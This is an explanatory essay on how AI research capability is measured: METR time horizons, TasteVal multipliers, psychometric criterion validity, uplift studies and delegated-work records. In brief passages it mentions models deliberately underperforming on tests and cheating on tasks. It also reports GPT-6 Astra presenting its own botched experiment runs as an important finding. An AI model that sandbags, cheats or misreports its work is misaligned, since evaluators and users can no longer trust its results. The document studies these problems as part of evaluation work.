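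The method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating each task's difficulty from both which models could do it and how long people took. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's graph.

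Researchers could avoid this problem by plotting each model's estimated ability instead of its time horizon. When Nguyen and Fithian did this, their rescaled estimates almost matched the time horizons from the standard method. The time-horizon graph may therefore track ability better than it tracks human time. But an ability score has no natural unit, and METR chose human time because people can understand it.

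### Running out of long tasks

As models improve, fewer of METR's tasks reveal much about them. Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon and β is again 0.8. It would pass a 15-minute task about 99% of the time, so METR would need about 22 such tasks to learn as much about the model as it could from one 12-hour task.

METR has few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a January 2026 update raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but even 31 was barely enough by the next month. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the test had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable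 with that set of tasks.

Running the model more often on the same tasks would not help much. Nguyen and Fithian's calculations suggest that if repeated attempts were independent, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%, so later attempts mostly repeat the first result.

New tasks are more useful but take a lot of work to add, because people have to do them too. About four people typically attempted each task, so a 30-hour task could take 120 hours of skilled work. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the existing tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, which Cotra says is more common for long tasks.

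Errors in human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler tried several ways of allowing for such errors. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were 50% too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

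Kinniment and colleagues concluded in METR's November 2026 update that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR still uses the time horizon and also calculates a capability index called MCI. Newsroom America reports that METR has added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The longer tasks raise the ceiling, but they make the scale depend more on estimates of how long people would take.

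Tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. A program can check the result of even a very long programming task, so developers can train models on such tasks. METR's tasks in designing evaluations and grading philosophical arguments still leave models plenty of room to improve, but scoring them depends on human judgement. The tasks with the highest ceilings may therefore have the least reliable scores.

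### TasteVal's two multipliers

Jaffe and Sherburn use problems on which scores can keep rising, so they don't need ever-longer tasks. Besides the compute multiplier, they report a performance multiplier, which measures the quality of the final result regardless of the compute used.

In their worked example, an expert finishes with a normalised score of 1 after 40 GPU hours. A model reaches the same score after 20 hours and finishes with 1.5 after 40.

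| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | Expert's 40 hours ÷ model's 20 hours to reach a score of 1 | 2 |
| Performance multiplier | Model's final score of 1.5 ÷ expert's final score of 1 | 1.5 |

The same run is therefore twice as good as the expert's by one measure and 1.5 times as good by the other.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. When the model is weaker, they measure how long the expert baseline took to reach the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 has a compute multiplier of 0.07, which means the baseline needed about 7% of the 40 hours, or just under three hours, to match what o1 achieved in the full 40.

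Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the performance multiplier by averaging a model's normalised scores on each task and then taking the geometric mean across tasks. With a geometric mean, a score of 4 on one task offsets a score of 0.25 on another. But a single zero would make the result zero, so they count a task as 0.01 if no run beats the weak starting solution.

The choice of 0.01 can matter a lot for weak models. A model that scores 0.5 on seven tasks and fails to beat the starting solution on the eighth has a performance multiplier of 0.31. If Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen 0.001 instead, its multiplier would be 0.23. The choice makes no difference for a model that beats the starting solution at least once on every task.

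### Linking models that are far apart

Comparing runs directly with the experts gives the compute multiplier a floor and a ceiling. Every run that ends below the expert baseline's first submission gets the same multiplier, however bad it was. Two models that pass the expert's final score after 20 hours both get a multiplier of 2, even if one finishes with a score of 1.5 and the other with a score of 3.

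Jaffe and Sherburn reduce both problems by using three reference points: GPT-4, the expert baseline and Claude Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, assigning the expert baseline the release date of Claude Opus 4.8. They then multiply by the ratios between references to express every result relative to the experts. If Opus 5.0 were 1.25 times as efficient as the experts and a newer model were 1.8 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, the newer model's multiplier would be 1.25 × 1.8 = 2.25.

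School test publishers do something similar to put exams for different ages on one scale. They often repeat some questions in the exams for neighbouring years, which lets them compare a ten-year-old's score with a fourteen-year-old's even though the two children answered none of the same questions.

Linking requires the extra assumption that a twofold saving means the same thing at every level. Halving the time to a mediocre result may take a different skill from halving the time to an excellent one. Errors in the links also multiply, so if two links are each 20% too high, the final figure is 44% too high. This affects the leading result, Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3, which comes from comparing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0 and then converting to the expert scale. Comparing Opus 5.5 directly with the experts would have missed some of its lead over Opus 5.0 but needed fewer assumptions.

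The performance multiplier counts improvement beyond the expert's result without any linking, but the task can limit it. Suppose the starting solution has a loss of 5.0, the expert reduces it to 4.0, and randomness in the data makes a loss below 3.2 impossible. The highest possible performance multiplier is (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 4.0) = 1.8, so a model that matches the expert can never double its score on this task, however capable it becomes. TasteVal's tasks leave a lot of room above the experts' results, so models may still be far from this limit.

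### Whether progress is speeding up

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated both multipliers from the same runs, but the two give very different impressions of recent progress. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no statistically significant change in pace.

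Diminishing returns can produce this kind of disagreement. In most research, the first hours bring larger gains than the later ones. In an invented example, an expert scores 0.50 after 8 hours and reaches 1.00 only after the full 40. Five successive models, A to E, each use all 40 hours.

| Model | Final score | Increase | Hours the expert needed for that score | Compute multiplier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
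| A | 0.50 | | 8 | 0.20 | |
| B | 0.59 | 18% | 10 | 0.25 | 25% |
| C | 0.71 | 20% | 14 | 0.35 | 40% |
| D | 0.84 | 18% | 22 | 0.55 | 57% |
| E | 1.00 | 19% | 40 | 1.00 | 82% |

The final scores, which are also the performance multipliers, grow at a nearly constant rate, while the compute multipliers grow faster with every model. The two columns differ only because each new model's score matches a part of the expert's run where progress was slower, so the same improvement in score saves more hours.

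This may explain part of the difference in TasteVal, but probably not all of it. Smoothly diminishing returns should bend the trend gradually, while Jaffe and Sherburn place a sharp break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. They found that two straight lines fit much better than one, but they did not test a sudden break against a gradual bend, which could look much the same with so few models on either side. The performance result is also uncertain, because the lack of a significant break (p = 0.12) does not show that the pace stayed constant.

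Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in both trends than in any one model's multiplier. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and a different set would tend to move all the models up or down together. That would change how the models compare with the experts but affect the doubling times less.

Other measures of AI progress also give conflicting results. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a benchmark called WeirdML V2. Models work without external tools on that benchmark, and developers have not focused their recent training on this. Epoch AI also had only about a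 year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could have missed a change.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, using item response theory to put models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted their compute multiplier against the ECI, a doubling of the multiplier corresponded to 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 but only 4.6 afterwards. A steady rise in the index would therefore have looked like a sudden acceleration in TasteVal. The relationship could have changed because models became unusually good at designing experiments, or because one of the two scales stretches or compresses differences at that level.

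A third kind of evidence is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity data break from their earlier trend, while the ECI and METR's MCI do not. METR suggests this is because models differ in how well they use additional output. Perplexity does not measure how much a model gains from writing out a longer answer, so a model could become much better at prediction without an equally large gain on tasks. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

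Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can settle such disagreements because AI capability has no good scale. A claim that progress is accelerating needs an interval scale, on which every step is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same change in temperature. Benchmark scores may do no more than rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. In that case, any rescaling that preserves the order fits the data equally well.

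On the pass-or-fail version of RE-Bench, Claude Opus 4 passed 19% of the time, Opus 4.5 passed 62% and Opus 4.6 passed 97%. The second gain was smaller than the first in percentage points (35 versus 43), but much larger on the log-odds scale (3.1 versus 1.9), which item response models use for ability. Depending on the scale, the same results could be used to argue that progress from one release to the next was slowing or speeding up.

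Lewis's objection also applies to hours and processor time. Equal numbers of hours need not represent equal differences in ability, as Nguyen and Fithian found for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Lewis is right that there may be no neutral answer to whether AI capability in general is accelerating, but more specific questions can have answers. If a company has too few processors and wants to know how much experimental time a model saves, a doubling every three months is a real acceleration, provided that the company's problems resemble TasteVal's. For a company that wants the best result it can get from 40 hours, the performance multiplier is more relevant, and it has grown more slowly.

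## Whether test scores predict research outside the test

A company can use a TasteVal score to plan its own research only if the score predicts results on problems outside the test. Psychologists check such predictions with criterion studies, which correlate people's test scores with a later outcome, such as job performance or publications. These studies found that creativity test scores are weakly related to later achievement, and that very high SAT scores at 13 are related to doctorates and patents decades later. The result depends on the criterion as well as the test, and research output is hard to use as a criterion.

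### Why research output is hard to use as a criterion

A few researchers produce far more than the rest. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. In a sample of 200, one or two very productive people can noticeably change the correlation between test scores and output. Analysing the logarithm of paper counts limits this problem, but a test that predicts who writes two papers instead of one may not predict who writes a hundred.

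Research also takes years to appear and attract attention. Schrader (1978) compared psychologists' scores on the SAT and the GRE, the American admissions test for graduate school, with how often other researchers later cited their work. The psychologists had finished college between 1954 and 1961, so even the most recent scores were well over a decade old when the study appeared. Waiting that long is impractical for AI models, because newer versions replace them within months.

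Resources and luck affect output too. A researcher with a large grant and strong colleagues will usually publish more than an equally able one with a heavy teaching load. Early success attracts more money and better students, so a small initial difference can grow. Most papers also have several authors. Giving each author full credit rewards people who join large teams, while dividing the credit equally undervalues whoever had the main idea.

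*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) describes further weaknesses of publication counts. Many graduates go into teaching or applied work and never try to publish. Among those who do try, the count partly reflects interest in research and persistence with journal reviewers. The GRE captures little of this motivation because it measures what people can do when they try hard for a few hours.

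### Whether quantity is a guide to quality

Publication counts would be a better criterion if the people who wrote the most papers also wrote the most important ones. Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, argued that they generally do. According to Simonton's equal-odds rule, each work has about the same chance of becoming important, however many its creator produces. In symbols,

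H = ρT + u,

where T is a person's total output, H is the number of important works, or hits, ρ is the hit rate and u is random variation. If one paper in 20 becomes influential, someone who writes 20 papers can expect one influential paper and someone who writes 100 can expect five.

The same arithmetic gives higher originality scores to people who list more uses for a brick. In that test it is a scoring flaw, but Simonton considers it a fact about creative careers. If scientists cannot tell in advance which of their ideas will succeed, they do best by trying many. A test of how many plausible ideas someone has could then predict their career better than a test of how good their ideas are on average. This fits Frederiksen and Ward's finding that students who wrote more hypotheses later reported more research activity.

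A strong correlation between output and hits is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because hits are part of total output. If every scientist wrote 20 forgettable papers and only the number of hits varied, total output would correlate perfectly with hits. But a scientist with one hit would have a hit rate of 1 in 21, and a scientist with ten would have a rate of 1 in 3, so the odds would be far from equal.

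Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tested a related idea in 2016 with the publication records of thousands of scientists. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers, which supports equal odds within a career. But scientists also differed in a stable personal factor, which Sinatra and colleagues called Q, that raised or lowered the impact of everything they wrote, which contradicts equal odds between people. Lu Liu and colleagues later found that scientists' most cited papers tend to cluster in "hot streaks", so the odds may not be constant within a career either.

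Simonton treats the rule as a baseline with exceptions, such as perfectionists who publish little but nearly always well. This is reasonable, but if people differ stably from the baseline, a test could measure quality as well as quantity.

The hit rate matters even more for AI agents because they can produce papers cheaply. An agent with a hit rate of 1 in 1,000 could still eventually write an influential paper, but someone would have to read about 1,000 papers to find it, compared with about 20 if the hit rate were 1 in 20.

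### How noise and selection hide a correlation

Measurement error lowers the correlation between a test and a criterion, an effect called attenuation. The formula for its size is the correction for measurement error in Torrance's follow-up, rearranged:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion).

Suppose the true correlation between research ability and research success is 0.50, the test has a reliability of 0.60, and the measure of success has a reliability of 0.50. The expected observed correlation is then 0.50 × √(0.60 × 0.50), or about 0.27. Researchers who ignored measurement error would conclude that ability explains 7.5% of the variation in success, when the true figure is 25%.

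How much of this error to correct for depends on the purpose. An admissions committee has to use the scores it gets, errors included, so Kuncel and colleagues corrected only for unreliability in the criterion. In the example, that gives 0.50 × √0.60, or about 0.39. The full correction, to 0.50, suits a psychologist who wants to know how the two abilities are related. A company choosing between AI models has to use the scores it gets, as the committee does, so the partial correction suits it better.

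Selection lowers the correlation further. Researchers can usually follow only the people who got in, and those people's scores vary less than all applicants' scores do. This is called range restriction. If u is the standard deviation of scores among those admitted divided by the standard deviation among all applicants, and selection depends only on the test, then

r(admitted) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

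When a programme admits the top 10% of scorers, u is about 0.41. A correlation of 0.50 among applicants then falls to 0.23 among those admitted. The correlation of 0.27 that remained after measurement error falls to about 0.12. A study would need roughly 580 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

Selecting people on several qualities can distort the results even more. Someone admitted with a low test score probably had something else in their favour, such as research experience or an outstanding reference. Among those admitted, low scorers may therefore be stronger in other ways, which can make test scores look unrelated, or even negatively related, to research performance.

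Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the correlation among all applicants, but they can also correct too much. According to SIOP, the American society for industrial and organizational psychology, many studies give a new test to existing employees who were hired without it, so their scores may vary nearly as much as applicants' scores. A standard correction would then inflate the estimate. For example, if the employees' correlation is 0.23 and selection has hardly narrowed their scores, correcting it to 0.50 would more than double a figure that needed little correction.

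### What admissions tests and work samples predict

Kuncel and colleagues corrected for both problems in 1,753 samples with 82,659 graduate students. The GRE then included general tests of verbal, quantitative and analytical ability and separate tests of subject knowledge. The table gives the corrected correlations for three outcomes.

| GRE test | Graduate grades | Number of papers | Citations |
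|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Quantitative | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Subject | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The tests predicted grades much better than research productivity. The quantitative test accounted for about 10% of the variation in grades but only about 1% of the variation in the number of papers. The correlations with research productivity were consistently positive, but some of the ranges Kuncel and colleagues estimated for them included zero, so the tests may not predict productivity at all in some settings.

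Subject tests were generally the best predictors. Kuncel and colleagues had expected this, because job knowledge usually predicts performance more directly than general ability does.

*The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes* (Feldon and colleagues, 2023), a newer meta-analysis, found weaker relationships. Scores predicted 4% of the variation in overall grades and 2.25% of the variation across all outcomes, equivalent to correlations of 0.20 and 0.15. Corrections raised Kuncel and colleagues' figures, which probably explains part of the difference. In both analyses, scores leave most of the variation among graduate students unexplained.

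TasteVal and RE-Bench resemble a different kind of hiring test, the work sample, in which candidates do part of the job, such as repairing an engine for a mechanic's job. For years, psychologists cited a correlation of 0.54 between work-sample scores and job performance. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for common hiring methods and estimated it at 0.33, about the same as for tests of general cognitive ability (0.31) and lower than for structured interviews (0.42).

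The lower correlation matters in practice. If test scores and job performance are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.54, whichever of two random candidates scores higher on the test will also be better at the job about 68% of the time. With a correlation of 0.33, this falls to 61%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Most of these studies measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, and most of the jobs have clearer goals and faster feedback than research does, so neither figure estimates how well a test would predict research performance. For AI evaluation, the lesson is that a task can closely resemble a job and still predict performance in it only modestly.

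### Finding a criterion for agents

Criterion studies are harder to do with AI models than with people, partly because there are so few models. General progress also makes almost any benchmark correlate with almost any useful outcome across several years of releases. But a buyer usually chooses among a handful of current models, so the range restriction is extreme. If a benchmark correlates 0.90 with useful work across all models, but the current leaders' scores vary only a tenth as much, the range-restriction formula gives a correlation of about 0.20 among the leaders.

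Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing outcomes task by task, as METR did for programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, an agent succeeds if its code passes automatic tests. Project maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, also consider whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the test-passing changes written by recent agents.

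Maintainers' decisions are a real criterion, since they determine whether anyone uses the code. But human programmers normally revise a first version after getting comments on it, and agents might have fixed many of the rejected changes with the same chance.

Rejected code can also save time. In an earlier study, METR (2025) estimated that changes that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on the changes METR reviewed. If a person could understand and check the agent's code quickly enough, fixing it would be faster than writing the change from scratch. The share of changes that maintainers accept can therefore understate how much an agent helps, even though its pass rate overstates how often it can finish the job alone.

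### METR's comparison of people using two models

Another option is to measure how much a model helps a person, since most researchers still work with agents instead of handing over whole projects. The obvious experiment has people do some tasks with AI and others without it. In METR's first such experiment, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers refused to take part in the second because they did not want to work without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the people who expected the most help from AI, which would make AI look less useful.

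Two other changes made the results hard to interpret. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how much time they spent on any one task. METR (2026) proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with better pay, so that more people would follow the conditions assigned to them.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants used AI. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

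Random assignment is the pilot's main strength. If people had chosen their own model, the better programmers might have picked the newer one. Nobody had to work without AI, so the problem that spoiled the earlier experiment should be much smaller. But because the pilot only compares two models, it does not show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

The 1.8 measures the time Fable 5 saved people in reaching a particular result, not the speed of the script they produced. Like TasteVal's compute multiplier, it could differ for an easier or harder target. METR also counted only active human time. If Fable 5 can work for longer without supervision, some of the saving may come from hours when the agent was working and the person was not. That benefits the person, but the project did not necessarily finish 1.8 times sooner.

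The pilot is another test rather than an independent criterion, because METR chose the task, which has a fixed metric and closely resembles one of the problems in RE-Bench. METR's new step was to test people and models together. A benchmark could overstate a model's usefulness if people find the model difficult to direct, and this kind of experiment would detect that. To validate a benchmark, METR would need to repeat the experiment with more models and more varied tasks, then check whether models with higher benchmark scores also help people more.

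Even a large saving of time may add little to the value of someone's research. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer without it but is not very important to the project. For this reason, METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value. The pilot avoids part of this problem because everyone did the same work, but it cannot show whether people would have chosen that work.

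### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. People graded the results against the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

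The results of an earlier round in October also differed from the index. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% in that round (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). At the time, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and Fable 5.1 was behind it (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In both rounds, therefore, the index was a poor guide to which of the leading models would do Epoch AI's work better.

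Range restriction alone could produce such results, so the index might still separate these models from those of two years earlier. The 17-point gap may also be less certain than it looks. The October round had 11 tasks. If the November round had about as many, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0 to 34 points.

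A score of 82% is also further from automation than it sounds. It is the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfied, and Epoch AI would hand over a task only if the work satisfied all of them. If a task had 20 items and a model met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 on only about 2% of attempts. It would need a success rate of nearly 97% per item to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real items are not independent, since one misunderstanding can make a model fail several, but a model can still satisfy most of the scheme and produce work that a manager would send back.

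The marking also averages scores across items, even though some mistakes are much worse than others. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A mistake like that can make a whole experiment misleading, even if the report does well on the other items.

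Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Leaving out solved tasks keeps the test useful for measuring further progress, but also makes it less surprising that no model met the standard on the remaining tasks.

Epoch AI's test is more independent of benchmarks than METR's pilot. The tasks come from a real job, many have no automatic score, and the graders know what the organisation needs. It is still a work sample, because Epoch AI selected the tasks and set up the attempts as a test. Work samples predict people's job performance only modestly, and Epoch AI analyses AI trends, which is different work from training frontier models.

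Its observations about research are more informative because they match evidence from elsewhere. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the shadow evaluations, where agents settled on a method early and rarely revisited it. The two teams used different tasks and graders, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain both results.

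### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI has evidence from research that its staff needed to do anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without human help. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports, the rates doubled or more between March and October:

| Estimated time for a person | March | October |
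|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models and makes them available to users. RE-Bench and TasteVal contain very little of either kind of work, so a high score on them would not have shown this difference.

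These rates are the closest of the three to an independent criterion, because researchers chose the tasks for their own work, not to test a model. But the trend is hard to interpret, because researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate accordingly. Suppose they delegate only two kinds of task, and agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving code. If monitoring rises from 20% to 60% of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so better delegation could explain part of the increase. Researchers may also have started to delegate harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the agents' progress.

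OpenAI could separate these effects by calculating what the October rate would have been with March's mix of tasks. Even then, tasks of the same type and length might have become easier or harder. The times are also estimates of how long a person would have taken, since nobody did the same tasks without an agent.

Completing a task is also only a step towards a research result. A researcher may get working code for an experiment that was not worth running. OpenAI's other records are a little closer to measuring research output, but they have the same problem as human publication counts. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August and was correlated with use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The company's computing power also grew substantially over the period, so researchers might have run more experiments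 even without better agents.

A more convincing study would assign delegated tasks to several models at random, so that researchers could not save the easiest ones for a favourite model. Some months later, staff who did not know which model had done the work could record whether the company still used the result. Comparing these records with benchmark scores from before the study would show whether higher-scoring models had produced more of the lasting results. Outsiders might not be able to check the evidence, since companies guard this kind of information. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

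## What test scores show about the automation of AI research

Following delegated work for months would give the best evidence of how far agents have automated AI research, but developers and governments have to make decisions before anyone has done such studies, so they rely partly on test scores. Kane's method of writing out the interpretation of a test score as a chain of inferences helps show how far the score can support a decision.

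### From a score to a decision about risk

Suppose someone argues that because Claude Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.3 on TasteVal, it could speed up AI research enough that its developer would need stronger safeguards. This argument requires three inferences beyond the observed score.

| Step | What it assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| From the observed score to the expected score on similar tasks | TasteVal's tasks are typical of small AI problems with a clear metric | New tasks of this kind, built by other people, on which the model does no better than experts |
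| From similar tasks to work in a laboratory | Good choices of experiment save as much time on large, unclear problems as on small, clear ones | Company projects that finish no sooner when the model directs the experiments |
| From work in a laboratory to a decision about risk | Research at the new speed would be dangerous without stronger safeguards | Evidence that the danger begins at a much lower or higher speed |

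The inference from test scores to performance on similar tasks has the most support. The confidence interval around the 2.3 accounts for chance in which tasks were selected, if the tasks resemble a random sample. But Jaffe and Sherburn kept only tasks that could be scored quickly and precisely, so the interval does not cover other kinds of problems.

Laboratory work often lacks that kind of scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric, the multipliers of two older models roughly halved. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell as much, it would be about 1.1. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

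Even if the full 2.3 carried over, research would speed up by less than that. Suppose that experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, so that

speed of research ∝ √(experiments × labour).

Making experiments 2.3 times as productive would then make research about 1.5 times as fast. Developers also improve models by using more computing power to train them. If better algorithms account for half to two-thirds of progress, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast. This estimate leaves out the time agents save by writing code, which TasteVal doesn't measure.

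The last step also depends on judgements about danger. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and objected that it overlooked the possible danger of a large acceleration before full automation.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A single success, once testers have checked it for cheating, shows that a model can do a task under the test's conditions. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have lacked the ability, had a poor scaffold or too small a budget, refused the task, or deliberately underperformed.

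The number of attempts matters too. A model with a 5% chance of success will fail 20 independent attempts in a row 36% of the time, but a company that can afford 100 attempts and recognise a success automatically will almost certainly get at least one success. A 5% success rate is much less useful for work that people have to check by hand.

Testers can rule out a capability most convincingly when a model is far below the level that would worry them. In 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. Even the top of that range is far shorter than a research project, which takes weeks or months. Such a gap is much harder to establish for current models because most of METR's tasks are now too easy for them.

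Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of its staff about what its models could do. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, citing its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. That absence is useful evidence because many people have used the model for months, but it would be much weaker evidence about a new model that only its developer can use.

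### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* and showed them examples of engineering evaluations. The tasks for agents included debugging code for graphics processors and programming a more efficient version of attention, a component of language models.

Six of the eight participants predicted that an AI system able to solve these evaluations could significantly automate AI research. Judging by some participants' descriptions of their work, such a system could take over half of their hours. The other two objected that research depends on harder and more open-ended tasks.

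Participants also disagreed about the pace. The two most optimistic expected agents to turn plain-language descriptions into code and experiments within five years. Two years later, TasteVal's Coder already does this. By contrast, one participant considered a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

All eight expected automation over those five years to be mainly of implementation, rather than of forming hypotheses or analysing results. That forecast now looks too cautious, at least for small problems with a clear metric, because Opus 5.5 beats TasteVal's expert baseline at designing experiments and learning from them.

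The majority's main prediction has been fairly accurate. Agents have saturated RE-Bench, a later test of research engineering, and now complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. But the sceptics were right that open-ended work would remain difficult, as the shadow evaluations showed. Eight people are too few to represent the field.

One participant warned that the number of hours automated might be a poor guide to the effect on research, because some short tasks hold up everything else while some long ones matter less.

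### Amdahl's law and the remaining bottlenecks

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If 80% of the work becomes 100 times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8 times faster.

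Making the automated part 1,000 times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.8 to 4.98, and no further improvement in that part could raise it past 5. Making the other 20% twice as fast instead would raise it to 9.3. If that 20% consists of choosing questions and judging results, even a small improvement in judgement could speed up research more than a huge improvement in coding.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan use the law to argue that progress may be slower than scores on verifiable tasks suggest. They expect agents to bring quick gains in areas such as efficiency, where a program can measure success, but doubt that such gains will lead to explosive progress. They add that there may be further bottlenecks nobody has noticed yet. For example, developers did not realise how important high-quality training environments for agents were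 until they started to use them.

The standard reply is that better work on verifiable problems could shrink the slow 20% or let researchers avoid it. Suppose an expert's ideas work 20% of the time and an agent's 5%. If the agent can test each idea for a quarter of the cost, both will find the same number of good ideas for the same money. More efficient software also frees processors for more experiments, and training on verifiable tasks may improve a model's judgement elsewhere.

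This reply works best when a small-scale test can identify a good idea. Researchers can confirm the value of some ideas only with a full-scale training run, which a company can't repeat hundreds of times. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is also harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as it is when someone chooses a new research direction.

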